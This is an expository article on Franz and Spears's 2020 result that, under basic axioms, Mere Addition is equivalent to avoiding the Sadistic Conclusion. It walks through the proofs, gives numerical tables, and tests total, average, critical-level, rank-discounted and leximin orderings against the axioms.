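# Franz and Spears on Mere Addition and the Sadistic Conclusion

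## What Mere Addition and the Sadistic Conclusion say

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy and welfare economics that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live. Economists can often treat the population as fixed and consider only how well off each person is. But a couple deciding whether to have another child needs a way to rank a smaller population against a larger one, as does a government whose climate policy will affect how many people the Earth can support. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers and economists have tested such rankings against short principles, most of which seem hard to deny when read alone.

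Two of those principles depend on whether a life is good or bad for the person who lives it. Mere Addition holds that adding good lives never makes a population worse. The other holds that adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones, and a ranking that violates it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Franz and Spears (2020) argue in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* that any plausible ranking satisfies either both principles or neither.

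### Lives, populations and rankings

Lifetime utility is a number that measures how well a person's whole life goes for them, so a terrible year in a good life does not make it negative. Zero marks a neutral life, which is as good for that person as a life with no experiences. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below zero are not.

Where the line falls depends on one's theory of well-being. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, gives the example of a life that consists of a few happy days. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would put it above zero, while someone who measures well-being against a list of objective goods might put it below. The formal arguments don't depend on settling this. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) point out in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* that the arguments need only some level of utility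 that corresponds to neutrality. They do need that level, because both principles refer only to the sign of a utility, and moving the zero would change which lives the principles cover.

A population is a finite list of lifetime utilities, one for each person who ever lives. For example, (100, −1) describes a world in which only two people ever exist, one with an excellent life and one with a life slightly worse than nothing. A population of n people is u = (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ). The sign ∪ joins two lists, so if u is (100) and v is (1, 1), then u ∪ v is (100, 1, 1). Because the people in u keep their utilities, u ∪ v represents adding the people in v without affecting anyone else. Ω is the set of all populations, Ω₊₊ is the set of those in which every life is positive, and Ω₋₋ is the set of those in which every life is negative.

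A list of numbers leaves out a good deal, such as whether people get what they deserve or share a culture. Greaves (2017) explains in the survey *Population axiology* that using such lists does not deny the importance of these things. It assumes that one can hold them fixed while comparing how well people's lives go.

A social ordering ranks all populations, of any size, by the relation "at least as good as", written ≿. If u ≿ v but not v ≿ u, then u is better than v, written u ≻ v. The ranking is transitive, meaning that if u ≿ v and v ≿ w, then u ≿ w. It is also complete, meaning that for any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. Completeness therefore rules out the view that populations of different sizes can't be compared.

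### The three principles

Parfit's discussion begins from a population A in which everyone has a life well worth living. A second population, A+, contains the same number of people at that same high level, and also an equal number of others whose lives are somewhat less good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes the step from A to A+ as Parfit's "mere addition": nobody loses anything, and some extra people get lives worth having. Mere Addition generalises the thought that such a step cannot make things worse:

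For every u in Ω and every v in Ω₊₊, u ∪ v ≿ u.

Under Mere Addition, adding happy people without harming anyone does not make the world worse. The principle does not imply that the addition makes the world better, or that anyone has a reason to create these people. Arrhenius and Greaves both use the wording "not worse", which is equivalent to "at least as good" if the ordering is complete. Greaves explains the principle's appeal by asking what could make the newcomers' arrival a change for the worse if they are, if anything, glad to be alive and they hurt no one.

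Arrhenius's paper of 2000 introduced the Sadistic Conclusion. An ordering implies it if, for some starting population, adding only negative lives is better than adding only positive lives:

For some u in Ω, some v in Ω₊₊ and some w in Ω₋₋, u ∪ w ≻ u ∪ v.

One case is enough for an ordering to imply the Sadistic Conclusion, so an ordering avoids it only if u ∪ v ≿ u ∪ w for every choice of the three lists. Despite its name, an ordering can imply the Sadistic Conclusion without ever treating the creation of miserable people as an improvement. It may rank both additions below the starting point, but rank adding the happy people lower than adding the miserable ones.

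The definition also lets the two added groups differ in size, and they do in every interesting case. If the groups are equally large, each person in the happy group can be matched with a worse-off person in the unhappy group, so any ordering that prefers a population better for some and worse for none will favor adding the happy group. An ordering can fail to do so when the choice is between many slightly good lives and a few slightly bad ones. Some readers may find it too strict to require that the good lives be preferred even then. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, considers this objection and replies that the paper's main results still hold if the groups may differ in size by at most one person.

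People look for alternatives to adding up utilities because of the Repugnant Conclusion, also from Parfit. This is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. In Sakamoto's illustration, ten people at utility 10 have a total of 100, and 101 people at utility 1 have a total of 101, so ranking by totals puts the second population first. The same happens however good the lives in the first population are, provided the second is large enough.

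### Three views and one example

Three social orderings will do for illustration. Each gives every population a score W and ranks populations by their scores.

- Total utilitarianism: W(u) = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Average utilitarianism: W(u) = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Critical-level utilitarianism: W(u) = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c), where c is a fixed positive number

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the critical-level view in 1984. It subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare, so a new life must exceed c to raise the population's score. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, since a population of lives below c has a negative score that falls further as more such lives are added. The average view also blocks it, because a population in which everyone has welfare 1 averages 1, whatever its size.

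Arrhenius uses a small case to show the drawbacks of such views. It starts with one person at 100, then adds either one person at −1 or two people at +1. The table gives the scores, along with those for adding one person at +1, with c = 5.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical level (c = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100) | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| (100, 1) | 101 | 50.5 | 91 |
| (100, −1) | 99 | 49.5 | 89 |
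| (100, 1, 1) | 102 | 34 | 87 |

On the total view, adding the two happy lives is better, by 102 to 99. On the average view, adding the one unhappy life is better, by 49.5 to 34, which is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view also violates Mere Addition, because adding one life at +1 lowers the average from 100 to 50.5. The critical-level view likewise violates Mere Addition and leads to the Sadistic Conclusion.

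Arrhenius aimed the example at a compromise theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng rather than at either of them. Ng's theory multiplies average utility by a factor that rises ever more slowly as the population grows. With the setting Arrhenius chose, the population with the unhappy life scores about 94 and the one with the two happy lives scores about 92.

Arrhenius notes that the problem arises even when the added lives are very good, rather than as poor as +1, as long as they fall a little short of those already there. Suppose there are 1,000 people at 100. Adding 1,000 more at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding a single person at −900 lowers it to just above 99. On the average view, adding the one life of extreme suffering is therefore better.

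These failures all involve a critical level above zero. The critical level is the utility at which adding a life leaves a population exactly as good as before. It is always zero on the total view, c on the critical-level view, and the population's current average on the average view. When it is above zero, adding some lives that are good for the people who live them lowers the score, which violates Mere Addition. If each such life lowers the score a little, adding enough of them lowers it more than adding one slightly bad life does. Reducing c while keeping it above zero only increases the number of good lives needed. At c = 2, a life at −1 lowers the score by three points and a life at +1 lowers it by one, so adding four of the happy lives is worse than adding the unhappy one.

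### Related, but how closely?

That reasoning suggests that orderings which violate Mere Addition generally imply the Sadistic Conclusion too, but it does not show that they must. Before 2020, the literature mostly went no further. Franz and Spears quote Arrhenius's remarks, in the unpublished typescript *Population Ethics*, that orderings violating Mere Addition "tend to imply" the Sadistic Conclusion and that avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion is a "less controversial assumption" than Mere Addition. Greaves also treats the average view's two failures as related but does not explain how.

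There was good reason to keep the principles apart. Mere Addition compares an enlarged population with the original, while the Sadistic Conclusion compares two enlarged populations with each other. The definitions don't require the two verdicts to agree, and Sakamoto has since constructed an ordering on which they differ. Its score has two parts, a transformed total with a ceiling and the geometric mean of the utilities (the nth root of their product), which drops to zero if anyone's utility is zero or less. Adding a life at +1 to a single life at 100 cuts the geometric mean from 100 to 10, and with a low enough ceiling the first part cannot make up the loss, so Mere Addition fails. Adding a negative life reduces the geometric mean to zero and also lowers the first part. Adding negative lives is therefore never better than adding positive ones, so the ordering avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.

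Arrhenius lists several authors who were also willing to give up Mere Addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, including Ng, who suggested that anyone unwilling to accept the Repugnant Conclusion should drop Mere Addition instead. Parfit also rejected the principle for cases where the extra people have lives only just worth living, and added that most people find it easy to believe that A+ is worse than A in such cases. Arrhenius cites Parfit's private correspondence and a referee's report for these views.

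It is much harder to find anyone who says as readily that adding misery can be better than adding happiness. Arrhenius built on that difference. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999), he calls Mere Addition controversial and says he has replaced it with logically and intuitively weaker conditions. His 2000 paper no longer requires an acceptable theory to satisfy Mere Addition, but requires it to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion and meet several other conditions. Greaves notes the same substitution in some of Arrhenius's later theorems and considers it important because not everyone finds Mere Addition compelling on reflection.

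A standard argument against opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion is to prove that any ordering which avoids it must violate some other principle. The argument is stronger if that principle is avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion, which is harder for them to give up than Mere Addition, a principle they can say they never believed. But this is an advantage only if a credible ordering can reject Mere Addition and still avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. If none can, opponents who gave up Mere Addition were already committed to accepting the Sadistic Conclusion, whether or not they noticed.

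Franz and Spears, both at the University of Texas at Austin, argue that Mere Addition and avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion are equivalent under a handful of basic axioms, which they say every social ordering defended in the economics literature satisfies. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson published a related theorem in 2005, but it covers only orderings that compare populations of equal size by adding up utilities, or some transformation of them. Franz and Spears wanted a result that also included newer orderings, in which the weight on a person's utility depends on that person's rank, counting up from the worst off. Their manuscript is dated 4 September 2020, and the paper was published that year in *Economics Letters*, volume 196, as article 109547.

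## How the proof works, step by step

Franz and Spears prove the two directions of the equivalence separately. The proof that avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion implies Mere Addition uses four axioms and takes several steps, while the proof of the converse uses two axioms and takes one line. Together, the proofs use five axioms, three of which are standard.

### The three basic axioms

Franz and Spears take their basic axioms from Blackorby and Donaldson's 1984 paper and treat them as minimal conditions for a plausible ordering. The first, Social Order, is that ≿ is complete, transitive and reflexive on Ω, where reflexive means that every population is at least as good as itself. The proof uses completeness at the very start, to infer that u is better than u ∪ v if u ∪ v is not at least as good as u. Without completeness, the two populations might be incomparable.

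Same-number Pareto, or Pareto for short, covers populations of equal size:

For all u and v in Ω with the same number of people, if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every person i and uᵢ > vᵢ for at least one, then u ≻ v.

So a population that is better for someone and worse for no one is better. The third axiom, Continuity, also applies across sizes:

For every u in Ω and every size m, the sets {v ∈ ℝᵐ : v ≿ u} and {v ∈ ℝᵐ : u ≿ v} are closed in ℝᵐ.

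Here ℝᵐ is the set of all populations of m people. A set is closed if it contains its own limits. In this case, that means if populations of the same size are all at least as good as u and get closer and closer to some population of that size, then that population is also at least as good as u. The proof uses an equivalent form of the axiom. If u is better than v, then v is outside the first set, which contains the populations at least as good as u. Because that set is closed, every population sufficiently near v is also outside it. A strict ranking therefore still holds after small enough changes in utilities, even if u and v differ in size.

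This axiom is slightly stronger than continuity within each population size, as Pivato (2018) notes in *Rank-additive population axiology*, where he uses an axiom of the same form. It still allows an ordering to jump when a person is added, because populations of different sizes, such as two and three, belong to separate spaces. Sakamoto relies on this to defend the continuity of an ordering on which one extra neutral life can destroy much of the value of a flourishing population.

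### Two axioms about adding people

The basic axioms leave almost everything open about how populations of different sizes compare. The other two axioms are about what happens as people are added. Write (v)ₙ for a list of n lives, each at utility v, so that (0)₂ is (0, 0). Consistent Expansion is then:

For every u in Ω, every real number v and every n ≥ 1, if u ≻ u ∪ (v)ₙ, then u ∪ (v)ₙ ≻ u ∪ (v)ₘ for some m > n.

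Under Consistent Expansion, if adding some number of lives at one level makes a population worse, adding some larger number at that level makes it worse still. The axiom requires only one such larger number, but it then applies to that number too, so the decline never ends, though it may slow. On the average view, for example, adding neutral lives one at a time to a single person at 100 lowers the score to 50, then to about 33, then to 25, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero. The axiom rules out orderings on which adding a few lives makes a population worse but adding more never makes it any worse than that.

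Together with Pareto and transitivity, the axiom implies that if adding n lives at some level makes things worse, then adding some larger number of lives below that level makes things even worse. Franz and Spears note the connection with a condition Arrhenius called the Addition Principle.

Negative Expansion is the counterpart of Mere Addition for lives below zero:

For every u in Ω and every w in Ω₋₋, u ≿ u ∪ w.

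Adding lives with negative utility never makes a population better. This principle sounds hard to deny, but the average view violates it. Adding a life at −1 to a population of one person at −10 raises the average from −10 to −5.5.

Mere Addition and Negative Expansion both use "at least as good as", so on their own they allow an addition to make no difference. Pareto rules this out. Suppose that adding a life at +2 left a population exactly as good as before. By Pareto, adding the life at +1 would be worse than adding it at +2, and therefore worse than adding nobody, which violates Mere Addition. So under any ordering that satisfies Mere Addition and the basic axioms, adding positive lives is always an improvement. By the same reasoning, Negative Expansion and these axioms imply that adding negative lives always makes things worse. Pivato writes both principles in this stricter form, so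 the difference in wording between the two papers does not matter here.

### From avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion to Mere Addition

Proposition 1 states that, given the three basic axioms and Consistent Expansion, any ordering that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion satisfies Mere Addition. The proof is by contrapositive. It starts from a violation of Mere Addition and constructs an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion.

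Suppose that u ≻ u ∪ v for some population u and some list v of positive lives. Franz and Spears move directly to a violation with only one added life. They don't justify this step, but it follows from transitivity. Suppose we add the people in v one at a time. If each addition left the population at least as good as before, u ∪ v would be at least as good as u, which contradicts our assumption. So at least one addition made the population worse, and we can use the population just before that addition as the new starting point.

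Adding the lives one at a time can change where the violation starts. On the critical-level view with c = 5, adding lives at 7 and 1 to a single person at 100 lowers the score from 95 to 93. Adding the life at 7 first raises the score to 97, and adding the life at 1 then lowers it to 93. The single-life violation therefore starts from (100, 7) rather than (100).

Let u be the starting population and v the newcomer's utility, so that v > 0 and u ≻ u ∪ (v). If the newcomer had a neutral life instead, the population would be the same size, worse for one person and better for no one. By Pareto, then, u ∪ (v) ≻ u ∪ (0). By transitivity, u ≻ u ∪ (0), which means that adding one neutral life makes this population worse.

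The Sadistic Conclusion, however, needs two enlarged populations, and they have to differ in size, since Pareto always favors the better of two single lives. This is where Consistent Expansion comes in. Since adding one neutral life makes u worse, there is some number m > 1 for which adding m neutral lives is worse still:

u ∪ (0) ≻ u ∪ (0)ₘ

Every added life in this comparison is exactly neutral, and the ranking is strict. Continuity therefore leaves room to move the utilities a little. First hold the population on the right fixed and lower the single added life to some ε₁ just below zero. Then hold the new population on the left fixed and raise the m added lives to some ε₂ just above zero. The result is

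u ∪ (ε₁) ≻ u ∪ (ε₂)ₘ, with ε₁ < 0 < ε₂,

so adding one negative life is better than adding m positive ones. The order of the last two moves matters, because how far the m lives can rise depends on how far the single life has fallen.

The whole argument can be run in numbers on the critical-level view with c = 5, starting from one person at 100.

| Step | Ranking | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mere Addition fails | (100) ≻ (100, 1) | 95 > 91 |
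| Pareto and transitivity | (100) ≻ (100, 0) | 95 > 90 |
| Consistent Expansion, with m = 2 | (100, 0) ≻ (100, 0, 0) | 90 > 85 |
| Continuity, lowering the single life | (100, −1) ≻ (100, 0, 0) | 89 > 85 |
| Continuity, raising the two lives | (100, −1) ≻ (100, 1, 1) | 89 > 87 |

The last row shows the Sadistic Conclusion in the same case that Arrhenius used against Ng's theory. Adding one neutral life is five points better than adding two, which limits how far the utilities can move. The single life's utility can fall to anything above −5. If it falls to −1, each of the other two must stay below 2, and if it falls to −4, they must stay below 0.5.

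Pareto is the only axiom in the proof that ranks populations of equal size against each other. The proof doesn't assume any particular way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, or even that everyone counts equally, so it also covers orderings that weight people by rank. Because the proof is so general, it guarantees only a mild instance of the Sadistic Conclusion, with one life barely below zero and m lives barely above it. Some orderings, such as the average view, imply much worse instances, but those depend on the details of the ordering.

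A lemma of Sakamoto's gives another way to see what Consistent Expansion contributes. It uses only Continuity and avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion, and it states that for every population u and every m,

u ∪ (0) ∼ u ∪ (0)ₘ,

where ∼ means "exactly as good as". An ordering that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion must rank one life slightly above zero at least as high as m lives slightly below it. It must also rank m lives slightly above zero at least as high as one life slightly below it. As all these utilities shrink towards zero, Continuity preserves both rankings, so one neutral life and m neutral lives are equally good additions.

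Adding more neutral lives after the first therefore makes no difference. If the first made the population worse, Consistent Expansion would require some larger number to make it worse still, which the lemma rules out. So adding the first neutral life does no harm. By Pareto, adding a positive life is better than adding a neutral one, which gives Mere Addition. Without Consistent Expansion, an ordering can count the first neutral life as a loss and the rest as making no difference. Sakamoto's ordering with the geometric mean does this, because the mean drops to zero with the first neutral life and stays there.

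### From Mere Addition to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion

Proposition 2 states that, given Social Order and Negative Expansion, any ordering that satisfies Mere Addition avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Take any population u, any list v of positive lives and any list w of negative lives. Mere Addition gives the first ranking below and Negative Expansion the second:

u ∪ v ≿ u ≿ u ∪ w

By transitivity, u ∪ v ≿ u ∪ w, which is what avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion means. Because both additions are compared with the original population, u, their sizes don't matter, and the proof doesn't need Pareto or Continuity.

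Franz and Spears credit this argument to Pivato, who observes that avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion follows from the other two principles. His framework assigns zero utility to everyone who does not exist, so creating a person with utility 1 is equivalent to raising someone's utility from 0 to 1. Mere Addition and Negative Expansion then both follow from Pareto. In Franz and Spears's framework, a population includes only people who exist, and Pareto ranks only populations of equal size, so Negative Expansion is a separate assumption that needs its own defense.

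### What the propositions leave to judgment

Under all five axioms, the two propositions together imply that Mere Addition and avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion are equivalent. But the paper's title refers to "all plausible" orderings, and Franz and Spears do not want to exclude the average view, which violates Negative Expansion. So they do not require Negative Expansion for plausibility, and instead argue by cases about orderings that satisfy the other four axioms.

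If such an ordering violates Mere Addition, Proposition 1 shows that it also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view is an example. If the ordering satisfies both Mere Addition and Negative Expansion, Proposition 2 shows that it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, as the total view does. There is no proof for orderings that satisfy Mere Addition but violate Negative Expansion. Franz and Spears set these aside because, they say, nobody has proposed or defended one and any such ordering is normatively implausible.

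No proof from the four axioms alone can close this gap, because there are counterexamples. Franz and Spears give one, a critical-level view with a negative critical level. If the critical level c is −5, each life adds its utility plus five to the score. Adding a positive life always raises the score, so Mere Addition holds, as do the basic axioms and Consistent Expansion. A single person at 100 scores 105. Adding two people at −1 brings the score to 113, while adding one person at +1 brings it only to 111, so adding the two bad lives is better.

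There is good reason to ignore this ordering. Pivato lets c be any real number when defining critical-level views, as do Bossert and colleagues, so the formula is familiar. But Greaves reports in her survey that defenders of these views propose a positive level, which is what blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. With c = −5, creating someone at −1, whose life is worse than nothing for them, improves the world whoever else exists, and it's hard to see why anyone would find that attractive.

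A less obvious counterexample combines the total and average views. It scores a population by its total if the total is zero or more, and by its average if the total is negative. This ordering also satisfies Mere Addition, the basic axioms and Consistent Expansion, and it agrees with the total view about every population whose total is not negative. But if the population is one person at −10, adding two people at −1 gives an average of −4, while adding one person at +1 gives −4.5, so the Sadistic Conclusion follows again. Anyone who rejects this ordering as implausible has to hold that adding bad lives cannot improve even a terrible world, which is Negative Expansion itself. The average view violates the same principle, and Franz and Spears count it among the orderings that economists have seriously defended.

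The title is therefore stronger than the theorem. Bossert and colleagues cite the result more carefully, as an equivalence that holds "under some additional axioms". This doesn't affect Proposition 1, which is the more important half for anyone who hoped to give up Mere Addition and still avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. It rules out that combination for every ordering that satisfies its four axioms, whether or not anyone has defended that ordering in print.

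### Running the proof in mirror image

The gap has a simple structure, which a further derivation, not found in Franz and Spears's paper, brings out. Suppose that Consistent Expansion also holds for improvements:

If u ∪ (v)ₙ ≻ u, then u ∪ (v)ₘ ≻ u ∪ (v)ₙ for some m > n.

The steps of Proposition 1 then work in reverse. If an ordering violates Negative Expansion, adding lives one at a time shows that some single negative life improves some population u. By Pareto, a neutral life would improve u even more. By the mirrored axiom, adding some number m > 1 of neutral lives is better than adding one. By continuity, this ranking still holds when the m lives are slightly negative and the single life is slightly positive, so adding negative lives is better than adding a positive one, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. With c = −5, the scores are 105 at the start, 110 with one neutral life and 115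 with two. Lowering the two lives to −1 gives 113, and raising the single life to +1 gives 111, the same pair as before.

So an ordering that satisfies the basic axioms and both forms of Consistent Expansion can avoid the Sadistic Conclusion only if it satisfies both Mere Addition and Negative Expansion. By Proposition 2, satisfying both is also enough. Given these axioms, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion is a stronger requirement than Mere Addition, even though Arrhenius considered it less controversial. Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion amounts to having a critical level of exactly zero for every population because, by Continuity, Mere Addition implies that adding a neutral life never makes things worse, and Negative Expansion implies that it never makes them better.

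## Testing particular orderings against the assumptions

We can test an ordering by checking whether it satisfies Mere Addition and whether it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. If it does both or neither, it fits the equivalence. If it does only one, it must violate an axiom. By the two propositions, an ordering that violates Mere Addition but avoids the Sadistic Conclusion must violate Pareto, Continuity or Consistent Expansion, and one that satisfies Mere Addition but implies the Sadistic Conclusion must violate Negative Expansion. One numerical case is enough to show that an ordering violates a principle, but showing that it satisfies a principle takes a general argument.

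| Ordering | Mere Addition | Avoids the Sadistic Conclusion | Failed axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | Yes | None |
| Critical level, c above zero | No | No | None |
| Rank-discounted | No | No | None |
| Average | No | No | Negative Expansion |
| Number-dampened (average times √n) | No | No | Negative Expansion, Consistent Expansion |
| Maximin (worst-off person only) | No | Yes | Pareto, Consistent Expansion |
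| Critical-level leximin, c above zero | No | Yes | Continuity |
| One-person populations first, then total | No | Yes | Consistent Expansion |
| Sakamoto's bounded total plus geometric mean | No | Yes | Consistent Expansion |
| Critical level, c below zero | Yes | No | Negative Expansion |
| Population size alone | Yes | No | Pareto, Negative Expansion |

Franz and Spears give many of these verdicts, and the rest follow from the definitions. The entry for the number-dampened view departs from theirs.

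### Number-dampened and rank-discounted views

Ng's compromise theory is a number-dampened view. Franz and Spears multiply average utility by n raised to a power between 0 and 1, such as the square root of n.

Rank-discounted views come from Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*. They line people up from worst off to best off and give each person a smaller weight than the one before. In the version Franz and Spears discuss, leaving aside an optional transformation of utilities, the score is

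W(u) = βu₍₁₎ + β²u₍₂₎ + … + βⁿu₍ₙ₎,

where u₍₁₎ is the utility of the worst-off person, u₍₂₎ that of the next, and β is a fixed factor between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on.

| Population | Number-dampened | Rank-discounted |
|---|---|---|
| (100) | 100 | 90 |
| (100, 1) | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| (100, −1) | 70.0 | 80.1 |
| (100, 1, 1) | 58.9 | 74.6 |

On both views, adding one life at +1 lowers the score, which violates Mere Addition. Adding one life at −1 also gives a higher score than adding two lives at +1, which is the Sadistic Conclusion.

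On the rank-discounted view, adding someone worse off lowers the weight on the existing person at 100 from 0.9 to 0.81, a loss of nine points. A newcomer at +1 contributes only 0.9, so the total falls. A newcomer at 10 would contribute exactly nine, so the critical level for this population is 10. On the number-dampened view, it is about 41.

Adding n people at +1 to the person at 100 gives a rank-discounted score of 9 + 81 × 0.9ⁿ. This keeps falling towards 9 as n grows, as Consistent Expansion requires. Franz and Spears list number-dampened views as satisfying the axiom too, but the square-root version does not. Its score falls to 19.9 when 98 people at +1 have joined, then rises, returning to 100 when 9,800 have joined, so adding more than 98 people never makes the population worse than adding 98 does.

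This slip doesn't affect Proposition 1, because the proof applies Consistent Expansion only to neutral lives. As neutral lives are added to (100), the number-dampened score falls to 71, then 58, then 50, and it keeps falling. Proposition 1 therefore needs the axiom only for neutral lives, and the number-dampened view satisfies this weaker version.

The main reason for a new theorem was that the 2005 result by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson does not cover rank-discounted views. Under rank-discounting, an extra point for someone at 10 is worth 0.9 if that person is worst off and 0.81 if one other person is worse off. No sum of utilities, transformed or not, can reproduce this, because the value of the gain depends on how well off other people are.

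### The Very Sadistic Conclusion

Asheim and Zuber recommend rank-discounting partly because it escapes the Very Sadistic Conclusion. An ordering implies this conclusion if, for any population, even one of terrible lives, some population of good lives is worse. The critical-level view with c = 5 implies it. For example, one person at −100 scores −105, while 27 people at +1 score −108.

Rank-discounting escapes easily under the formula above, because good lives always give a positive score and bad lives a negative one. Asheim and Zuber's general version also subtracts a constant c from each utility, but the shrinking weights limit how far a large number of people can lower the score. With c = 5 and β = 0.9, no population of good lives scores below −45, while one person at −100 scores −94.5.

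The names of the two conclusions are not used consistently. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, calls the comparison of whole populations the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius's original Sadistic Conclusion is about adding people to an existing population, and the people already in it affect the ranking here. Starting from one person at 100, adding one person at −50 gives a rank-discounted score of 36, while adding eleven people at +1 gives 34.4. So an ordering can avoid the Very Sadistic Conclusion and still rank adding a dreadful life above adding a few mildly good ones. The average view also avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

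Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that their view violates Mere Addition, and they treat this violation as a possible exception to the view's otherwise good record. They point out a common objection to Mere Addition, which is that adding people with low positive well-being may increase inequality. But by Proposition 1, anyone who rejects Mere Addition on these grounds and keeps the other axioms must also accept the Sadistic Conclusion.

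A defender can limit how severe the Sadistic Conclusion gets, though milder cases remain. Asheim and Zuber prove that if transformed utilities have an upper bound, there is some number of people at some negative utility level whose addition is never better than adding good lives, whatever the starting population.

### Maximin, size and leximin

Maximin ranks populations by their worst-off person alone. *Rank-discounting and population ethics* (2017) treats it as the extreme case of rank-weighting, in which everyone above the lowest rank has zero weight. Adding a life at +1 to a population of one person at 100 lowers the score from 100 to 1, so Mere Addition fails. Maximin still avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding bad lives can never leave the worst-off person better off than adding good lives would.

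Maximin violates two of the axioms. It ranks (1, 100) and (1, 50) as equally good, contrary to Pareto. It also breaks Consistent Expansion, because adding one neutral life lowers the score from 100 to 0 and adding more neutral lives leaves it at 0.

Ranking populations by size alone satisfies Mere Addition, because adding anyone is an improvement. It also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding two people at utility −1 is better than adding one at +1. This ordering violates both Pareto and Negative Expansion. With total utility as a tiebreaker between populations of equal size, the ordering would satisfy Pareto but still imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

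Leximin satisfies Pareto, which maximin fails. It compares the worst-off people, then the next worst off if those are tied, and so on. It needs a further rule to compare populations of different sizes, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) proposed one in *Leximin population ethics*. As Asheim and Zuber state it, the rule adds imaginary people at a critical level c to the smaller population until the sizes match.

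When c = 5, we compare (100) with (1, 100) by padding the first to (5, 100), which is better, so Mere Addition fails. We compare (−1, 100) with (1, 1, 100) by padding the first to (−1, 5, 100), which is worse. The same happens for any good and bad additions, because padding with people at 5 does not remove the worst-off of the bad newcomers from the comparison. The ordering therefore avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.

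This critical-level leximin satisfies Pareto and both expansion axioms but fails Continuity. For every ε above zero, (ε, 1) is better than (0, 100), yet (0, 1) is worse. The proof of Proposition 1 therefore fails at the step that uses Continuity. Adding one neutral life to (100) is better than adding two, since (0, 5, 100) is better than (0, 0, 100), but the ranking reverses if the one added life has utility even slightly below zero.

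Arrhenius suggested a different rule, which Asheim and Zuber also call critical-level leximin. It compares the smaller population with an equal number of the worst-off people in the larger one, and uses c only if the two groups tie. Like the padding rule, it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion and fails Continuity. When c is zero, the padding rule satisfies Mere Addition, but Arrhenius's rule still violates it.

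Asheim and Zuber prove that rank-discounting approaches Arrhenius's rule as β approaches zero. With β = 0.01, adding two lives at +1 to the person at 100 is better than adding one at −1, so the familiar example no longer yields the Sadistic Conclusion. But if the original person is at 300, adding the bad life is better again, with a score of 0.02 against 0.0104 for adding the two good lives. A low enough β removes any particular case, but other cases remain for every β above zero.

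Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off has a reason to reject Continuity, so leximin is a principled way for one principle to hold without the other. But it has implications that are hard to accept. Under the padding rule with c = 5, ten billion people at 100 are worse than ten billion and one people at 5.1. Under Arrhenius's rule, any population is worse than a single person who is slightly better off than its worst-off member, and Asheim and Zuber think this disqualifies the rule.

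### Orderings that fail only Consistent Expansion

Bossert and colleagues (2022) describe an ordering that ranks every one-person population above every larger one and makes all other comparisons by total utility. It satisfies the three basic axioms, including Continuity, which allows the abrupt drop in ranking from one person to two.

Mere Addition fails, since (100) is better than (100, 1). But any addition produces a population of at least two people, and the ordering ranks such populations by total welfare, so adding good lives is always better than adding bad ones. Consistent Expansion also fails, because adding one neutral life to (100) makes things worse, but adding more makes no further difference.

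The ordering also ranks one person in agony above billions of flourishing people. Bossert and colleagues use it only to show that one of their impossibility theorems would fail for a wider class of orderings.

Sakamoto's ordering, the bounded total plus a geometric mean, has the same structure. Using the arctangent as the bounded function, which can never exceed about 1.57, gives these scores:

| Population | Bounded total | Geometric mean | Score |
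|---|---|---|---|
| (100) | 1.56 | 100 | 101.6 |
| (100, 1) | 1.56 | 10 | 11.6 |
| (100, 1, 1) | 1.56 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| (100, 0) | 1.56 | 0 | 1.6 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 1.56 | 0 | 1.6 |
| (100, −1) | 1.56 | 0 | 1.6 |

The last score is very slightly below the two above it because the bounded total still falls. The equal scores for one and two neutral lives illustrate Sakamoto's lemma that neutral lives after the first make no difference.

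The lemma also explains why these two orderings are similar. Every ordering that avoids the result of Proposition 1 by violating only Consistent Expansion must impose a one-off loss on some population, all of it when the first neutral life is added.

Sakamoto calls the ordering unacceptable and gives the example of a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people. Adding one neutral life lowers its value so much that no improvement in the other lives can make up for the loss. With the arctangent, the utopia with the neutral life added scores less than 1.6, while one person at 2 scores 3.1.

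This verdict only partly supports Franz and Spears's use of "plausible", because Sakamoto objects to the size of the loss, and a one-off loss can be small. One example, which is not from the literature, ranks populations by total utility plus a bonus equal to the lowest utility in the population, with the bonus set to 0 if that utility is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. This ordering satisfies the basic axioms. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding people with good lives always leaves a higher total than adding people with bad lives, and never a smaller bonus. But it violates Mere Addition, since one person at 100 scores 101, and adding a second at 0.1 lowers the score to 100.2.

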